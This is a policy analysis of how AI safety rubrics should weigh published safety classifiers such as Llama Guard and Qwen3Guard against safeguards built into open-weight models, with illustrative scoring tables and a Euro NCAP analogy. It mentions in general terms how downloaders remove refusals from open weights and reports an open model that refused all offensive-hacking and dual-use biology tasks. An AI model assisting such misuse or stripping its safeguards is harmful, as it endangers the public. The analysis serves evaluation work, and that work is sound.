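Meta seems to have received no credit here for Llama Guard. Meta published it with a paper in December 2023, but the count for Meta in 2023 is zero, so the paper isn't on the list unless someone assigned it to a later year. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, because Llama Guard deals mostly with ordinary harmful content.

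OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, after AI Lab Watch's latest update in September, so if it is on the list, the Institute must have added it. OpenAI's publication total doesn't show whether it is included, and Alibaba's total of four doesn't show whether Qwen3Guard is.

### Ratings of transparency and of safety frameworks

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models. Its first edition came out in October 2023, two months before Llama Guard. This kind of rating is better suited to assessing a classifier's documentation than its effects. Alibaba's documentation of Qwen3Guard is useful disclosure, but a company could document a poor classifier just as thoroughly.

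SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates the frameworks in which companies explain how they will handle severe risks. It weights four parts equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The Future of Life Institute reproduced SaferAI's June 2025 scores. For risk treatment, where safeguards matter most, Anthropic scored 40%, OpenAI 36%, Google DeepMind 23%, Meta 19% and xAI 18%.

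These scores cover only the framework documents, not model cards. A published classifier therefore counts only if the company also writes it into its framework. Meta's current framework doesn't mention Llama Guard, so if SaferAI still applies the same rule, Meta could release a far more accurate version without changing its score.

SaferAI also looks for pairs of thresholds in each framework. A "key risk indicator" (KRI) shows that a model is becoming dangerous, and a "key control indicator" (KCI) shows that a safeguard is working well enough. One criterion reads "Most KRI thresholds have corresponding qualitative containment KCI thresholds". Containment means controlling who can get at the model, so this criterion covers security rather than filters. But a company could pair thresholds for a filter in the same way, by promising that once a model can help novices make a known pathogen, its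 filter will stop 95% of such requests.

The company would have to run the service itself to check whether that promise holds in use. This kind of criterion covers both a classifier's quality and its use, and a published classifier can meet only the quality part.

Because SaferAI uses fixed weights, readers can calculate how much each criterion counts toward the overall score, which they can't do with the Institute's method. The containment criterion is half of a group weighted at 35%, which is part of a larger group weighted at 30%. That larger group is in a section weighted at 65%, within a part that makes up 25% of the total. Multiplying these gives about 0.9% of the overall score. A company can see in advance that improving on this criterion will hardly affect its rating, and outsiders can argue that the weight should be higher or lower.

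## How should a rubric weigh the classifiers against built-in safeguards?

A rater with fixed weights, such as SaferAI, has to decide in advance how many points a published classifier is worth. That decision can change a ranking more than the developers' work does.

Suppose three open-weight models have similar abilities. Each gets a model-level score for the safeguards in its weights and a tooling score for any classifier its developer offers with it, both out of 10. Release A has fairly good safeguards in the weights and no classifier, so it scores 6 at the model level and 0 for tooling. Release B refuses very little but comes with an excellent classifier, so it scores 2 and 9. Release C has decent safeguards and a decent classifier, so it scores 5 and 6.

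The scores are invented, and the four rules in the table are illustrations, not any rater's published method.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for tooling | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Equal credit | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Small fixed share (80/20) | 4.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Separate scores: severe misuse | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Separate scores: ordinary use | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

With the 80/20 split, for example, Release A gets 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8.

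Release B ranks last if the rater ignores tooling and ties for first if tooling gets equal weight, although its developer has done nothing different. The same change in weights moves Release A from first to last. If tooling earns no credit, B's developer would have to raise B's model-level score from 2 to 5 to match C, so persuading the rater to change the weights might be much easier.

### No credit for tooling

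If a rating covers only catastrophic misuse, giving the classifiers zero weight is defensible, because the people who matter most for such a rating have private copies of the model and won't install a classifier.

Another argument for zero credit also applies to ordinary use. Anyone can run B's classifier with A's model, so a deployer who wanted the safest combination would take A's weights and B's classifier. The classifier is useful, but it isn't a safety reason to prefer Release B. This argument is weaker if B's developer built the classifier around the particular mistakes B's model makes, or if most deployers just use whatever comes with the download.

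Casper and colleagues come closest to this rule in published work. They compared what the developers of 10 widely downloaded language models and several image and video generators had reported about five kinds of technical safeguard. The five include curating training data, tamper-resistant training and testing how the model behaves after tampering. Their comparison has no column for published classifiers, but in a footnote they name Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, and call such tools "meaningful contributions to the open-weight safety ecosystem".

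A rater shouldn't turn that comparison into a rubric. Casper and colleagues write that it records how much each developer disclosed, not whether the safeguards work, so it isn't a scorecard. The developers of six of the 10 language models mentioned curating data for safety, only OpenAI reported tampering tests, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. A rubric with only these columns would give most developers a zero in most of them, so it would do little to rank them.

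Points aren't necessary to get a classifier released, since Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA all published classifiers while ratings gave them little or no visible credit for it. The usual objection to giving no credit, that it discourages companies from building useful tools, may apply more to the tedious work after release, such as testing the classifier in Bengali or retraining it after someone finds a way around it. Reputation often motivates safety work, as François and colleagues noted, and a good rating is one way to earn it, so a rater who gives no credit loses the chance to encourage this follow-up work.

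### Equal credit

The case for equal credit starts with the deployer, who has to assemble an open model's filters. François and colleagues point out that the available tools often duplicate each other and don't work together, which adds to development time and cost. A developer who publishes a classifier that works with its model on the first try saves deployers some of that effort. For a school that wants a homework helper, the saved effort could matter as much as the model's own refusals.

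How A's and B's releases compare depends on how many deployers run B's classifier. Suppose A's model refuses 60 of every 100 harmful requests, B's model refuses 20, and B's classifier stops 90% of the harmful answers B's model would give.

- With the classifier running, B gives 8 harmful answers, compared with 40 for A.
- Without it, B gives 80.
- On average, B does better than A only if the classifier screens more than about 56% of the harmful requests, since 80 − 0.56 × 72 is about 40.

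Even this calculation favours B, because it assumes that nobody uses the classifier with A. If A's deployers ran the classifier as often as B's and it worked equally well, A would give half as many harmful answers as B at every adoption rate. Equal credit therefore makes sense only if people who use a developer's model are much more likely than everyone else to run that developer's classifier. That could be true, but there are no adoption figures to check it against.

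Equal credit also rewards publicity. Training a classifier costs far less than training a large model, and a company can announce one with a blog post and a few benchmark scores. If half the rating depends on tooling, releasing a classifier is probably the cheapest way to move up the rankings. Casper and colleagues warn researchers to watch for "safety washing", in which something is mistaken for safety progress. A rater can guard against this by giving credit for evidence that a classifier works and that people use it, and none for the announcement.

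Even if better evidence showed that B deserved its 9 for tooling, averaging would still hide its model-level score of 2 from someone who plans to download only the weights. One solution is to require a minimum model-level score before tooling counts. With a minimum of 4, B would get no tooling credit, and its equal-credit score would fall from 5.5 to 1.

### A small fixed share

With a fixed share of 20%, a classifier can add at most 2 points out of 10. This rule is attractive because it is simple and hard to abuse. Developers know in advance how many points a good tool can earn, readers still get a single number, and B's excellent classifier doesn't lift it out of last place. The rule also seems fair to a company like C, which did reasonable work on both kinds of safeguard.

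But why 20%? If w is the share of the score that goes to tooling, the three releases score:

$$A = 6(1-w), \qquad B = 2+7w, \qquad C = 5+w$$

Release A leads when w is below one seventh (about 14%), Release C leads from there to 50%, and Release B leads above 50%. B passes A at about 31%, but both are behind C by then. Both 10% and 20% sound like "a small share", but a rater who chose 10% would put A first, with 5.4 points to C's 5.1, while a rater who chose 20% would put C first.

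There is no clear reason to choose between a weight of 10% and one of 20%, because the right weight depends on adoption rates that nobody has measured. A rater who wants a single number could at least publish the ranking at several weights, so readers can see whether a company's position depends on the weight chosen.

### Separate scores for severe misuse and ordinary use

A rubric that publishes two scores doesn't have to choose how much weight to give the classifiers. The severe-misuse score counts only the safeguards built into the model, while the ordinary-use score also counts the classifiers and other safety tools released with it. A government official worried about biological weapons can use the severe-misuse score, and a school can use the ordinary-use score.

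The best reason to report the two scores separately is that they concern different groups of people, and an average would describe neither group. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

MLCommons already does something similar with its benchmark. One results page has a table for "bare models" and another for "AI systems", which may include filters. Mistral Large with output moderation has a Very Good in the systems table, and Google's Gemma 2 9B has a Good in the bare models table. MLCommons tells readers to consider the grade for the configuration they use.

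Car safety offers a more developed precedent. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, has to deal with safety equipment that buyers can leave out. Under its 2026 rules (*Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol*, 2025), the base rating generally counts only equipment that comes as standard on every version of the car. A manufacturer that expects three or four stars can pay for a second rating that includes an optional "safety pack".

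The difference can be large. Auto Express' *High scores for Renault and Subaru in latest NCAP tests* reported that the Toyota Hilux got three stars with standard equipment and five with its pack, while the Kia Niro got four and five. The Hilux is a real counterpart to Release B, and a buyer who saw only the five-star rating could easily have bought the standard truck, which had three.

Several of Euro NCAP's conditions would suit classifiers:

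- A car that does very badly without the pack doesn't qualify for a second rating, so optional equipment can't rescue it.
- The pack can include only equipment for safe driving and avoiding crashes. Protection during a crash has to be standard.
- The manufacturer must commit to fitting the pack to at least half of the cars it sells while the rating is valid, and must report the figure every year.
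- Advertisements must show the base rating and generally can't show the higher one alone.

In CarExpert's *Safety tech not making new cars too expensive says Euro NCAP*, Euro NCAP official Schram defends the two-rating system as a way to serve both cost-conscious and safety-focused buyers. Schram says that when a manufacturer leaves safety equipment optional, "it's a clear choice not to put this in as standard". Two ratings make that choice visible, and two scores for an AI model would likewise show when a developer had put its effort into a classifier and neglected the weights.

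The comparison with cars fails in some ways. Unlike a car manufacturer, which knows how many safety packs it sells, an AI developer doesn't know how many people run its classifier. Some people who download a model also want to remove its safeguards, whereas most drivers want their brakes to work. And Euro NCAP doesn't count equipment as standard if buyers can have it left out. Applied strictly to open weights, that rule would exclude refusal training as well as classifiers, since a downloader can remove either.

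Separate scores also have a practical drawback, because companies will quote the better one. An AI rater probably can't control how developers advertise, but it can refuse to publish the ordinary-use score without the other beside it. For a rater willing to give up a single ranking, reporting separate scores seems the best of the four rules, because it doesn't require guessing how much harm each group of users causes.

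### What to check before giving credit

Any rule that counts tooling needs a way to tell a 9 from a 3. A rater could ask seven questions:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Release date | Could deployers get a suitable classifier on the day the weights came out? |
| Fit | Does it cover the model's languages and the harms the model could cause? |
| Error rates | Has the developer published recall and false positive rates for each language and harm? |
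| Licence | Can a business legally run and adapt the classifier with this model? |
| Default configuration | Does someone who follows the developer's instructions end up with a working filter? |
| Maintenance | Does the developer update the classifier when people find new ways around it? |
| Default use | Do the developer's own service and its hosting partners run it unless a customer switches it off? |

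The release date is the easiest criterion to check. OpenAI would lose some points for releasing gpt-oss-safeguard twelve weeks after gpt-oss, but not all of them, because many deployers start using a model months after its release. Checking whether a classifier fits the model and the risk being rated takes more work. A classifier tested only in English deserves little credit if the developer advertises the model in 30 languages, and one that covers only harassment deserves none under a heading about biological weapons.

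To find error rates, a rater has to read what the documentation says under its safety headings. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 75.2% had documentation with safety-specific fields, but these sections often relied on general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the model had been tested or when it failed. A rater who gave points for having a safety section would reward three quarters of these models and learn almost nothing. The rater also can't assume that popular models have better documentation, because Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related terms.

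A permissive licence makes a classifier more useful, since a small company can adapt it without hiring a lawyer, but the same licence on the model makes it hard to require a filter. Chae and colleagues argue that standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant rights too broad to allow restrictions on use. Of the 500 models, 61.4% had permissive licences, and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. A rater could give credit for a permissive licence on the classifier and separate credit for a filter requirement in the model's licence. The credit for the filter requirement should be small, because developers have few ways to detect violations, and Tse and colleagues note that restrictions often disappear when people upload modified copies.

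The default configuration probably deserves more points than anything else a developer fully controls. Someone who follows Meta's two-command instructions for Muse Glimmer gets a chat page with no filter. If those commands also started a small classifier, every home user who kept the defaults would have one. The classifier would have to fit on the same graphics card as the model, which is a good reason to test the instructions on ordinary hardware before awarding the points.

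Raters need to check maintenance repeatedly, because a classifier that was good in 2024 may be easy to fool now. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) provides for a review every 12 months, in which the manufacturer confirms that the car's hardware and software haven't changed, or that any changes would still meet the criteria. Euro NCAP can suspend the rating if it gets no confirmation. An unchanged classifier, however, can become less effective as new attacks appear, so an AI rater could test each one against newly published attacks every year and let the credit lapse if recall dropped too far.

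Default use is the best evidence that a classifier protects anyone. A developer that runs its published classifier on its own service has to deal with the false alarms, which suggests that the tool is usable. OpenAI wouldn't get full marks, since its own products rely on the more accurate Safety Reasoner, which it hasn't released. Good filters on the developer's service aren't enough, because they don't come with the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes this point about Z.ai.

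Hosting partners could report the share of a model's hosted traffic that passes through a classifier, which is the closest equivalent to Euro NCAP's sales figures. An AI rater could set a low target for this share and raise it later, as Euro NCAP did. An earlier version of the car rules, the *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting (VSSTR) Protocol* (2019), asked for the pack on 25% of cars sold in the first three years and 55% in the next three. A manufacturer that missed a target had a year to catch up before it lost the optional rating. If a developer can't get the figure from its partners, the rater should leave these points out instead of guessing.

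Distributors sometimes make optional equipment standard. CarExpert reports that the cheapest version of the Kia K4 has a four-star rating in Australia without its safety pack, but that every K4 delivered there currently includes the pack. A large hosting company could do the same with a classifier by switching it on for all its customers, as Google Cloud once did with Llama Guard.

### Who should get the points?

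Small developers often can't afford to build their own classifiers. Meta had an in-house team to label thousands of prompts for Llama Guard, which a laboratory with 20 employees would struggle to match. A rubric that gives tooling credit only for original classifiers therefore partly measures the size of the company.

A rubric should give credit for the protection that deployers receive, whoever wrote the classifier. Suppose Release A's developer picks an existing classifier, tests it with A's model, publishes the error rates and includes the classifier in the installation instructions. A's users may then be as well protected as if the developer had built one. If this work earns a tooling score of 6, Release A has 6 for both parts and comes first under all four rules. A sentence in the model card that recommends "appropriate guardrails" should earn nothing, because the deployer still has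 to choose, test and install a classifier.

This approach also avoids giving companies credit for duplicating existing tools. A seventh general-purpose classifier would help deployers less than good instructions for using one of the existing six.

The company that built the borrowed classifier still deserves credit for making it available, because the tool protects other developers' users and possibly people on forums that don't use a chatbot at all. A rater can recognise this under a separate heading for contributions to safety research, like the Future of Life Institute's count of published work, and still credit each developer for setting up the classifier properly.

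But then the same tool can count twice for a company that does both, which may be reasonable if the two headings reward different work. Counting it a third time, through the benchmarks, is harder to defend. Suppose a tester reaches Release B through a host that runs B's classifier, and the filtered results raise B's model-level score from 2 to 6. Under the 80/20 rule, B now gets 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6 and moves from last place to first, ahead of C's 5.2, because the classifier's effect is credited both as a tool and as the model's own behaviour. The rater can prevent this by basing the model-level score only on tests run with the classifier off.

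### Why the credit should shrink as models become more dangerous

A classifier removes a much larger share of ordinary abuse than of harm by determined attackers (32% versus 2%, by the rough estimates earlier). As a model's dangerous capabilities grow, determined attackers account for more of the total harm it could cause, so the classifier removes a smaller share of that total.

Suppose a weak model would cause 100 units of ordinary harm and 10 of severe harm. The classifier prevents 32 units of the ordinary harm and 0.2 of the severe harm, or about 29% of the total. A much more capable model might cause the same 100 units of ordinary harm but 1,000 of severe harm. At the same rates, the classifier would prevent 32 + 20 = 52 units, only about 5% of the total.

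The increase from 32 to 52 units makes the classifier more valuable, so giving it more credit would be fair in a rating of how much good a company's tools do. In a rating of how safe a release is, the 1,048 units that remain matter more, and the classifier does little to reduce them. The 20-unit increase is also no more certain than the 2% estimate behind it.

Published proposals support the general idea of stricter standards for more capable models, but they don't specify how heavily to weigh classifiers. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for releases well below them. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open their models in proportion to demonstrated safety. A classifier provides little evidence of how the model will behave without it.

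A highly capable model can still lack good safeguards in its weights. The Next Web describes tests by SaferAI in which an open-weight model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Releasing an excellent classifier with the open model would help careful deployers, but scoring that classifier generously could make a serious weakness in the model look minor.

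A rater who needs one overall score can build the shrinkage into the separate scores, by giving the severe-misuse score more weight for more capable models. With the same three releases, the results would be:

| Weight of the severe-misuse score | Resulting share for tooling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (weak model) | 40% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 25% | 4.5 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 80% (very capable model) | 10% | 5.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

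B's classifier is enough to put it ahead of A when the model is weak, but when the model is very capable, A is first and B is far behind. The percentages are as arbitrary as the 20% in the fixed-share rule, but the shift toward A as capability increases is not.

To choose a row, the rater needs to know how dangerous the model is after someone has removed its refusals, since that is the version an attacker would use. OpenAI published such tests for gpt-oss. Most developers apparently don't, and in 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers were testing these risks comprehensively. Where the tests are missing, the rater could estimate the danger from general science and programming benchmarks and choose the stricter row when in doubt. The developer could challenge that choice by publishing the tests.
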